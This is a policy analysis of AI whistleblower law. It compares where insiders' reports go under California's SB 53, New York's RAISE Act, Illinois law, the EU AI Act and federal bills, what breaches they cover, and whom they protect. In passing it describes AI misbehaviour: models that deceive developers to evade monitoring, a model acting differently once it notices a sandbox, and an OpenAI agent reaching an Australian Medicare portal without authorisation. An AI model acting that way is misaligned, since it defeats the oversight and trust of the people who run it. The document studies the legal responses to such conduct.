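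The bill's confidentiality protections also have gaps. Only officials who need the information could see an incident report, but any state attorney general could sign up for copies. The bill exempts certain auditors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on public access to government records, but not incident reports, which could be withheld only under the Act's general exceptions.

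A more serious problem is that the developer could obtain an insider's report if the Secretary of Commerce acted on it. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and, in an emergency, could do so without notice to the developer. This would be much quicker than suing for a penalty, but the developer could then demand a hearing. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information on which the order relied, including any insider's report, and the bill makes no exception for the insider's identity.

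Congress may not vote on this version at all. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would expand incident reporting. Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, has circulated its own draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it combines incident reports to the Department of Commerce with protection for whistleblowers. Only that department could act to stop a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge. Anthropic has an interest in how hard it is for the government to stop its models, but its draft does at least include both a reporting channel and whistleblower protection.

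Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican remains in the White House.

### Britain's list of prescribed persons

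Under Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker has relatively straightforward protection when she reports wrongdoing to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator that ministers have listed for particular subjects. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within those subjects and that what she says is substantially true. If she reports to somebody outside her employer who is not on the list, she will usually have to meet stricter conditions.

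The list covers fields such as data protection and financial services. In 2025 it did not include the AI Security Institute, the government unit that tests advanced models. Members of Parliament are on the list, but only for subjects that it already assigns to someone else. An AI insider could report a misuse of personal data to the Information Commissioner, but would have no obvious body to tell if her company had skipped a test for biological weapons.

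Ministers could add the institute to the list by order, without a new Act of Parliament. This would be a modest improvement, because insiders could report to a body able to understand what they disclose. But the institute enforces no law against developers, so it might have to ask the company whether a report was true.

### Comparing the candidates

The public bodies with the most technical skill often have the least power, and the British case is an extreme example. The table compares six kinds of body that might receive reports. Its entries are rough judgements about typical bodies, and a well-drafted law could improve most of them.

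| Receiving body | Power to act | Technical skill | Independence | Ability to hold secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Can investigate and sue | Usually little, though New York and California are hiring | Elected in both states; answers to voters rather than the governor | Good during an investigation, weaker once a case reaches court |
| AI regulator, such as the EU AI Office | Enforces the AI rules itself | Should be high, since AI is its main work | Depends on its parent body | Good if it restricts access internally |
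| Emergency agency | Coordinates the response to a disaster | High for disasters, low for AI models | Usually answers to the head of government | Used to sensitive plans, less so to hiding a source |
| AI safety institute | Little or none over developers | The highest in most governments | Often needs developers' cooperation | Used to handling developers' secrets |
| Labour department | Can deal with retaliation | Little on AI | Has little stake in AI policy | Limited, since the employer must answer the complaint |
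| Legislature | Can summon witnesses and change the law | Depends on a few staff | Independent of the executive, but partisan | Poor, with many members and a taste for publicity |

In choosing which body should receive reports, a government should give legal power more weight than technical skill, because skill is much easier to share. An attorney general who receives disputed test results can ask a safety institute whether they look genuine, without revealing who sent them. A safety institute that receives the same results cannot use the attorney general's authority to demand the rest of the file unless it hands over the case.

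However, an official who knows nothing about AI may not realise that a report is urgent, and so never ask the institute for help. He could mistake a report that "the model noticed it was in a sandbox and behaved differently" for a curious software fault. At least one of the people who first read the reports must therefore be technically competent, wherever the other experts work.

Safety institutes would also face a conflict of interest. Where developers give them access to models voluntarily, the institutes have to stay on reasonable terms with those developers. If an institute passed on a tip that led to a large fine, the company and its competitors might give it less access, so the institute could be tempted to settle the matter quietly. A legal right of access would remove much of this temptation. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would partly provide this by making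 audits and incident reports mandatory, although it would also let CAISI collect fees from large developers.

Independence from politicians may be harder to arrange. Several proposals in Congress would send reports to the Department of Commerce, which also decides which American chips companies may sell abroad. Lau and colleagues summarise reporting by The New York Times on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Commerce agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. That may be true, and a dispute about chips does not show how the department would treat a report about AI safety. But insiders must decide whether to trust the department before they report, and stories like this may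 make them less willing to do so.

The European Commission has a milder version of the same problem, because it polices AI companies and also wants Europe to lead the world in AI. If someone reported that a European company had skipped a test shortly before an important release, some Commission officials would have reason to hope the report was wrong. The AI Office's limits on who may read a report help here too, since they keep it from officials with other priorities as well as from the company.

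A legislature is a poor first recipient for a confidential report, but it could be a good second one. If the responsible authority ignores a report for political reasons, a committee can ask why. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members of the House have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents using its members' contacts in industry and intelligence. The caucus is voluntary and lacks a committee's formal powers. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. An insider who wanted to report to Congress would still have to guess which office to contact.

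Labour departments should handle complaints about retaliation, which often depend on why an employer dismissed someone, a question these departments already know how to investigate. There is no reason for them to be the first to receive reports of safety breaches, such as a missing safety test.

Where a dedicated AI regulator with technical staff and its own powers exists, it is the best body to receive reports. Creating one just to read insiders' reports would be hard to justify, since an office that received 20 a year would not have enough to do. Until there is a regulator, an attorney general with a small technical team is a sound choice. New York has announced such a team, and California has less so far.

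### California's two offices

In California, developers' incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and insiders' reports go to the Attorney General. This split works well in the engineer's case because nobody has been hurt, there is no emergency, and the question is whether a company broke the law, which the Attorney General is the right person to answer.

Suppose a model deceives its developer during internal use, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The company reports this to the Office of Emergency Services as a surprising technical failure. An employee tells the Attorney General that the safety team had predicted exactly this failure and that managers had overruled the team. The emergency officials have not seen the employee's report, so they may accept the company's explanation. The Attorney General's staff may not know that the company has given the other office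 an explanation to compare with the employee's.

SB 53 allows the two offices to pass reports to other state agencies but does not require them to. They are supposed to consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security first. This is sensible, but it could also give a cautious official a reason not to share a report.

There are some good arguments for keeping two offices. A company may be more candid with an agency that cannot sue it. For the same reason, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the aviation regulator. Two offices may also protect insiders, because the officials who regularly discuss incidents with developers will not know who has complained about those developers.

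The argument that people report more candidly to a body that does not enforce the rules is weaker for AI companies than for pilots. Pilots report to NASA voluntarily and get some protection from penalties in return. Under SB 53, developers must report, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if they do not, and the Office of Emergency Services may pass their reports to the Attorney General. A company's lawyers will therefore write with the Attorney General in mind, whichever agency receives the report.

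The argument about protecting insiders is better, but it only justifies keeping insiders' reports with the Attorney General, not withholding companies' reports from her. California could keep both reporting channels and send her a copy of every incident report as it arrives. Her staff could then check an insider's account against the company's without asking the emergency officials about a particular firm, which might reveal that someone there had made a report. Similarly, the federal FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general choose to receive the incident reports that developers send to the Department of Commerce.

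The Attorney General should also share some information with the Office of Emergency Services. Ganz and Koch point out that the Office can specify in detail what developers' required assessments must contain. If three insiders from different companies complained that their employers stopped testing too early, the Attorney General could tell the Office about the pattern without naming the insiders or the companies. The Office could then require every developer to state how long it tested and why it stopped.

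Neither improvement would give California enough people who understand the reports. Two offices now need technical help, and if each hired only one expert, an important report could arrive while that expert was away. A small shared team would be cheaper and more reliable. The team could read the technical part of an insider's report while the Attorney General withheld the insider's name and any other identifying details.

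## Which breaches should insiders be able to report?

An authority can enforce only the duties that the law imposes, so deciding what insiders may report starts with what the law requires of AI developers. A channel can also accept warnings about dangers that no duty covers.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in early July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the California and New York laws. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

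All three states regulate "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserve the heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as a large one. The number has probably grown since. The AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

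### What developers must do

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one, from 2028 | No public framework, but must evaluate models and mitigate systemic risks |
| Report on each new model | Public | Public | Public | Technical documentation, which the AI Office can demand |
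| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 | None |
| False statements | Banned | Banned | Banned | Fines for misleading the Commission when it asks for information |
| Highest penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

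In each state, a framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, secures its unreleased models and manages the risks of using them internally. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording gives its Attorney General grounds to object to a vague framework, and it should give insiders more definite promises to compare with what the company does.

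When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Anyone can see whether the report exists, but only insiders can tell whether it matches the results. If nobody ran the biological-weapons test, the engineer's employer has to leave it out of the report or invent a result, so one skipped test can easily lead to another breach. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use. The public never sees these summaries, so outsiders can't notice a false one.

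The incident deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company that wants more time can keep an internal inquiry open and say that it has not discovered anything yet. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. An engineer's worried email to her manager might start the 72 hours, and she would know when she sent it. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

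Only Illinois requires an audit; California and New York have no equivalent duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, its fee must not depend on its conclusions, and it must have access to all the material it reasonably needs. The access requirement partly answers the worry that an auditor cannot know about a test result the company leaves out, because an insider who knows about the result can report that the company broke the requirement.

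The ban on false statements covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, statements about following their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Insiders can sometimes find out what managers knew when the company made a statement. Journalists and researchers can compare public statements, but they usually cannot find this out.

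Insiders could waste their effort reporting some breaches under all three state laws, because those breaches carry no penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, publish a basic report on each model and avoid misleading statements about risk, but only large developers face penalties under these laws for breaching those duties. If a start-up with $200 million in revenue hides an incident, its employee can report a violation of SB 53, but the Attorney General would need another law to punish the company.

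The AI Act relies less on companies' own promises. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, mitigate the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure. However, people can disagree about what counts as "adequate". A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, but companies that have not signed it can show in other ways that they comply with Article 55.

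### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Two definitions decide many of the close cases in the American states. Besides the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material" and to involve a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

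- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere and from the lawful activity of the federal government.

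LawAI points out some odd results. If a model threatened hundreds of lives through separate events at different times, the deaths might not arise from a "single incident". A human-directed cyberattack does not count, however large. The threshold also suggests that a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

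SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

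New York and Illinois use the same four.

California law has two different definitions of a critical safety incident. The one above determines which incidents developers must report. The other, in the state's Labor Code, helps determine which employees count as safety staff with special protection. It also includes thefts of model weights that damage or destroy property without hurting anyone. If a thief copied a model's weights and caused only financial damage, the theft could be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but the company might not have to report it.

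### Three ways to draw the material scope

A legislature can limit reports to breaches of listed obligations, so that every valid report concerns an enforceable rule. The European Commission's whistleblower tool works roughly this way. An engineer can read the list before she risks her career, officials know what they would have to prove, and the developer knows what its staff may disclose.

A list also has to anticipate how a company might misbehave. If a developer lies to investors about having run a safety test, the lie may matter more than the missing test, but a list of AI duties might not include it. The person reporting, who is unlikely to be a lawyer, also has to match what she saw to the right item on the list.

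California's general whistleblower statute is broader and protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law. The engineer can describe what happened and leave officials to decide whether it broke SB 53, a securities law or both. The statute also covers reports about new legal duties, such as those SB 53 created, without needing to be amended. An office with such a wide scope will receive reports about other subjects, which it must pass on. According to LawAI, California's Attorney General already has to refer whistleblower hotline calls to the appropriate authority.

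Even this broader scope excludes dangers that are legal. LawAI gives the example of a model that, after a little manipulation, provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. LawAI was writing about an early draft of SB 53, but the final definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention conventional explosives either. If the company's framework doesn't cover them, releasing the model may not breach any AI safety obligation.

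A danger clause is meant for such cases. The U.S. Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a bill, would protect reports of an "AI violation". It defines this as a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" that threatens national security or the public's health or safety. Because the danger must be specific, a resignation letter calling the industry reckless would not qualify, but test results showing that a particular model can help someone build a bomb might.

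Illinois's general whistleblower statute and the law that protects federal employees already have danger clauses, as LawAI notes. New York's general law also covers dangers to public health and safety. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, but the general law makes this less serious. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has a narrower general law, and SB 53 adds protection only for safety staff who report catastrophic risks.

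The best argument against a danger clause is that officials may have no rule to enforce. LawAI says that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The Attorney General could question the developer, warn another agency or ask legislators for a new rule, but the developer might face no consequences for declining to cooperate. The insider would then have taken a serious risk to report something the government could not act on.

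Companies also worry that employees could use a vague danger to justify giving away trade secrets. LawAI suggests protecting reports of dangers only when they go to a secure government office. This seems a good compromise, because the public gains little if secret details of a dangerous model reach anyone else. It would require a change to trade-secret law. The federal immunity for confidential disclosures covers only reports of suspected violations of law, and the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. If an employee revealed a trade secret to report a danger that broke no law, her employer could argue that she had no immunity, so her act was unlawful and the bill did not protect her.

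The bill has two other weaknesses, both easy to fix. It covers violations of federal law but not state law, so a breach of SB 53 alone would not qualify. It also covers a failure to respond to a danger, but not the danger itself. If an engineer told her manager about a danger on the day she found it, the company would not yet have failed to respond. A sympathetic court might protect her anyway, but the text should do so explicitly. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends covering violations of both state and federal law, as well as dangers to public safety, health and national security, whatever their cause.

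This combination is the best of the three models, because each part covers cases that the other would miss. A danger clause would be a poor way to report the missing biological-weapons test. Because the company never ran the test, nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, and the engineer would struggle to point to a specific danger, though she could easily point to the company's broken promise. If the company had run the test, found that the model could help an amateur and released it without breaking any rule, there would be a clear danger but no breach to report.

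Legislators can also reduce the need for a danger clause by imposing broader duties. Because the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, a serious danger that a company knows about and ignores may already be a breach. To enforce this duty, the AI Office must prove that the risk was systemic and the company's response inadequate.

### Reasonable belief and good faith

Few insiders see enough to be certain that a breach has occurred. An engineer may find no test results because another team stored them elsewhere, so a law that protected only accurate reports would discourage careful people from reporting. Most whistleblower laws instead base protection on what the person believed, and they apply two different standards to that belief.

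An employee reports in good faith if she sincerely believes what she says, although some laws and employers take good faith to depend on her motives too. A reasonable belief standard also requires that a reasonable person would have believed it, and Ganz and Koch would make that person someone with similar expertise to hers.

An engineer who searches the test database, finds no results and reports a missing test meets both the good-faith and the reasonable-belief standards, even if the results later turn up in another folder. A colleague who reports the same thing after hearing a rumour may be honest, but his belief is probably not reasonable. If a third employee has copies of the records and reports them because she is angry about her bonus, her belief is reasonable, but an employer could use her anger to dispute her good faith.

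Reasonable belief is a better standard than good faith for protecting reports to the government, because officials need an angry employee's records as much as anyone else's. Ganz and Koch want the law to say that motive is irrelevant, because employers often use mixed motives to defeat otherwise valid claims. A good-faith standard helps frightened or junior staff, who may not know whether their evidence is strong enough. It makes more sense for reports made inside a company, where a mistaken report does little harm and a manager can often check it in an afternoon.

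SB 53 uses both standards. Safety staff may use a large developer's anonymous internal process if they believe in good faith that something is wrong, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. LawAI notes that an employee who used the internal process properly, but on weak evidence, could lose her anonymity, suffer retaliation and have no claim under the law's retaliation provision. Legislators could fix this by protecting anyone who uses the internal process in good faith and keeping the stricter standard for reports to the state.

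Danger clauses make reasonable belief harder to judge. It is much easier for an engineer to have good grounds for believing that a test is missing than for believing that a new kind of model creates a material risk of killing more than 50 people in one incident. LawAI worries that this will discourage people from reporting under SB 53. A standard of "substantial and specific danger" helps because it does not require anyone to estimate how many people might die.

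### A disputed promise at OpenAI

A person can also be sure of the facts but unsure whether they amount to a breach. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The headline repeats the watchdog's allegation, not a finding by a court or regulator.

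OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The model was the first to reach that level, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model, where, according to Fortune, it wrote that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

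OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as capable of "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". An outsider might therefore doubt that the exception applied, although the description does not prove that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

An insider who shared the watchdog's interpretation would have had a good claim to reasonable belief, even if a court later preferred OpenAI's reading, because the company itself had called the wording ambiguous. She might also have supplied evidence that the Midas Project lacked about which safeguards were running on the day of release and how OpenAI's staff had understood the framework beforehand. If staff had agreed with the watchdog until shortly before the launch, the clarification would look more like a change of policy. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change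 to its framework within 30 days, with a justification.

In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard for models used on a large scale inside the company.

The Midas Project, a watchdog, complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that developers write the standards they are judged by. Vague standards make this worse because they are harder to breach. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and legislators could apply the same rule to safety frameworks. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, and insiders would have a better idea of what counts as a breach.

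### Six cases

The table applies the laws to five invented cases and one real one, treating the New York and Illinois laws as if all their duties were already in force. The last column shows whether the federal bill would protect a report. The other entries describe breaches of AI safety obligations.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
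| A large developer skips a test that its framework promised | Breach | Breach if the evaluation is inadequate without the test | Only if the company also failed to respond to a specific danger |
| It tells the public that a catastrophic risk is lower than its tests suggest | Breach, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | Probably no breach, unless it also misleads the Commission | Perhaps, if it broke another federal law or hid a specific danger |
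| It never reports that a model deceived it and escaped monitoring | Breach if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Breach only if serious harm followed | Perhaps, as a failure to respond to a danger |
| It protects a model's weights poorly | Breach if it promised better | Breach if the protection is inadequate | Yes, for state-of-the-art systems |
| It releases a model that helps people build conventional explosives, which its framework does not mention | Probably no breach | Perhaps, if the risk is systemic | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the response inadequate |
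| An OpenAI agent gains access to an Australian Medicare portal | Probably no duty to report it as an incident | Probably no duty to report it | Arguable |

The federal bill is broadest on security, where it covers any lapse that "could potentially allow" a theft. An employee would not have to show that anyone had stolen the weights, that the company had promised better protection or that a theft would be catastrophic. This is sensible because a company cannot take back a stolen model, so officials need to hear about the weakness in time for it to be fixed.

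In the explosives case, employees in New York and Illinois might have protection under their states' general whistleblower laws, even though the developer had not breached the new AI laws. An employee in California would probably have neither a breach to report nor a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and disclosed it to the government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. That delay is longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. It also exceeds California's 15-day limit, unless OpenAI found out in the last week of August.

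But those deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, and gaining access to a portal is not one in itself. If nobody suffered bodily injury, the access would probably qualify only under the deception category, which requires that the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends mainly on harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if SB 53 had required a report, OpenAI would have had to send it to California's Office of Emergency Services, so telling Australia would not have been enough.

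An OpenAI employee who thought in August that the company was waiting too long would therefore have had few clear options under California law. She could have looked for a broken promise in OpenAI's framework, perhaps about containing its agents. If she worked on safety incidents, she could have argued that an agent that could enter one government system might do much worse in another. But she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the risk was catastrophic. A breach of Australian law would not have helped her, because California's general statute covers only federal, state and local law. The federal bill might have protected her if she could show a specific danger to public health or safety, but Congress had not passed it.

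The simplest remedy is to require developers to report any case where their model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system, whether or not anyone is hurt. An employee could then report a missed reporting deadline without having to prove a catastrophe. In New York and Illinois, the agencies that receive incident reports must include any recommended updates to the law in their annual reports, so both states will have a chance to consider this change every year. California's annual review of definitions covers which models and developers SB 53 regulates, but not what counts as an incident.

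## Who should be allowed to report, and must they go to their employer first?

California law does not protect everyone whose reports state officials will read. For example, a contractor who tests models for a developer in California can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, but the state's whistleblower statutes will probably not help her if the developer ends her contract because she called.

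The hotline statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.7*, covers calls from any "persons who have information" about a possible violation of law. The California Legislature also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. But protection from retaliation is mostly for employees.

Officials have good reason to read reports from more people than the law protects. Reading a stranger's report and setting it aside takes little effort, whereas protecting someone limits an employer's freedom to decide whom it works with. But an insider may mistake an open invitation to report for a promise of protection. The EU Whistleblower Directive addresses this by requiring authorities to explain on their websites who qualifies for protection. SB 53 does not require this of the Attorney General.

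### California's two tiers

California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of SB 53. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal information site, the statute applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. This helps AI safety researchers, who, as Ganz and Koch explain, routinely raise concerns as part of their work. Without such a rule, an employer could argue that a researcher was only doing her job and so was not a whistleblower.

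SB 53 protects a smaller group, "covered employees", when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on the safety-testing team would almost certainly qualify, and a recruiter would not.

Many jobs fall in between. Suppose an information security engineer looks after the servers that hold a developer's model weights. He discovers that an intruder could copy a model able to help people make biological weapons. The company's framework describes its security too vaguely for him to identify a broken promise, so he is protected only if he is a covered employee.

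LawAI sets out a broad and a narrow reading of the definition. The broad reading covers the engineer, because the Labor Code counts a theft of weights that causes a loss of property as a critical safety incident, and his job is to prevent such thefts. The narrow reading includes only the safety team, or even just its members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide. The company could argue that the engineer's job is to keep intruders out of all its systems, including payroll, and that he has no specific responsibility for critical safety incidents.

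Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the definition unprecedented and a high bar because the incidents it refers to are so severe. The bar is somewhat lower than this suggests, since the definition concerns the employee's responsibilities and doesn't require an incident to have happened. The engineer still has to guess how a judge would describe his job, and he may not learn whether he guessed right until after the company has fired him.

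An employee who is unsure whether he is covered might get a clue from how the company tells him about his rights. A frontier developer must inform covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year and making sure they acknowledge it. A notice doesn't tell him whether he is covered, but if he has acknowledged a letter, the company will struggle to deny that he is. Legislators could require the letter, and also require developers to tell all other employees that the company does not consider them covered. An employee who disagreed could then dispute the company's view before he needed the protection.

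Coverage depends on a person's job, not on the subject of the report. If the security engineer is covered, he can report a biological risk outside his field, provided his belief is reasonable. A biologist who prepares training data may understand that risk much better but have no protection for reporting it.

The one advantage LawAI sees in the restriction is that people responsible for safety incidents should make better-informed reports. But the reasonable belief standard already discourages uninformed reports without excluding the biologist. Three business groups, quoted in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), also complained that people can disagree about what counts as a danger to public safety, whereas existing law draws a clear line at illegality. The restriction does little to answer this objection, because safety staff can disagree about danger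 as much as anyone else. Protecting every employee who reasonably believes that the risk exists would be simpler and fairer.

Being a covered employee under SB 53 can help even when there is a violation to report. California's general whistleblower statute does not restrict employers' actions against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, but it protects only covered employees.

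### Contractors, evaluators and other outsiders

The table shows whom each law protects from retaliation. The federal bill is still pending, and some entries are interpretations that no court has tested.

| Person | California: violation of law | California: catastrophic risk without a violation | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee | Yes | Only a "covered employee" | Yes | Yes |
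| Former employee who reports after leaving | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
| Independent contractor | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Employee of an outside evaluator or auditor | Only against her own employer | Probably not | Only against her own employer | Yes |
| Board member who is not an employee | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Investor | No | No | No | Yes |
| Relative whom an employer punishes for someone else's report | Yes, if an employee | No | No | Yes |

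An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection in September 2025. LawAI considers this a serious gap because frontier developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). Some contractors may still have a claim. A long-term, full-time contractor for a single developer might persuade a court that she is really an employee. The general statute also treats a "client employer" as an employer, so a worker whom a staffing agency sends to a developer may have protection against both the developer and the agency.

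Most of these arguments don't arise under the U.S. Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, because it names current and former employees and contractors. Gantt, a Harvard law student, cites this broader coverage as one of two main reasons to prefer the bill to SB 53. The Directive's list is longer than the bill's. People who report to EU bodies, such as the AI Office, also get the same protection as those who report to national authorities.

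Outside evaluators are the most important group that the federal bill leaves unprotected. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe researchers at independent organisations who test a model before its release, often under an unpaid partnership with the developer. Such a researcher might see that the developer reported only the favourable results, or that it designed a test that understated the model's abilities. The bill forbids retaliation by an "employer", which it defines as someone who pays the person for work. Because the developer does not pay the researcher, the bill would not stop it from responding to her report by cutting off her access to its models.

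Her own organisation pays her, so under the bill it could not fire her for reporting. But the organisation may depend on the developer's goodwill for its next project, and it cannot make the developer keep working with her.

A contractor's employee who assesses the risk of critical safety incidents has one argument, though an ambitious one, that SB 53 covers her. The law defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain responsibilities, which include assessing that risk, and does not expressly require her to work for the developer. A court would probably reject this argument, because legislators deliberately removed contractors from the bill.

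In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, proposed a better rule for the federal bill. It would protect anyone who has a written agreement with a developer giving them access to a non-public AI system or related safety information. The ban on retaliation would apply to any company that can influence the person's work through a written contract, whether or not it pays them. A developer that shows outsiders an unreleased model will nearly always want them to sign a confidentiality agreement, which under this rule would help prove that they were protected.

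The proposal would also protect organisations. This matters to audit firms because a developer can punish an unwelcome report by replacing the firm without acting against the individual who wrote it.

Gitau and colleagues cite Lawson v. FMR as a precedent, in which the US Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's contractors. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the employees in that case accused their own employer of retaliating, whereas an evaluator also needs protection from the developer. The Act's earlier history is better evidence for a broad definition. Two senators who had written its whistleblower provision complained that the Department of Labor's narrow interpretation had led it to dismiss more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of the dismissed cases came from employees of private subsidiaries of public companies,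 and Congress amended the Act in 2010 to cover those employees.

Board members may also learn of breaches, partly because SB 53 requires large developers to show them employees' internal reports. If a director reads that managers ignored a warning about a skipped test and tells the Attorney General, California's whistleblower statutes do not protect her unless she is also an employee. The Directive covers both board members and investors. Ganz and Koch would include board members but do not mention investors. Leaving out investors matters less, because they seldom see test records and can usually afford their own lawyers.

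Relatives mainly need protection from punishment for somebody else's report. LawAI points out that couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, and says that SB 53 does not protect family members. That is true of SB 53's whistleblower section, but the general statute forbids employers from retaliating against an employee because a family member made a protected report. If the engineer reports the missing biological-weapons test, which is a violation, her husband's employer may not punish him for it, but he has no such protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law. Ganz and Koch would protect close relatives, co-workers and anyone who helps a person report, in both situations.

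### The company's internal channel

SB 53 requires large developers to have a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a violation of the Act or a danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer must update the reporter monthly and report to its officers and directors quarterly. These updates are important because SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. With the quarterly reports, a director can at least ask why a case opened in January is still open in June.

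Reports made through such a channel may not stay anonymous for long. SB 53 does not require the company to open the channel to anyone but covered employees, and LawAI warns that a small group of possible authors makes it easier to work out who wrote a report. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the writer. If only three people know about the flaw that the security engineer describes, leaving out his name will do little to hide him.

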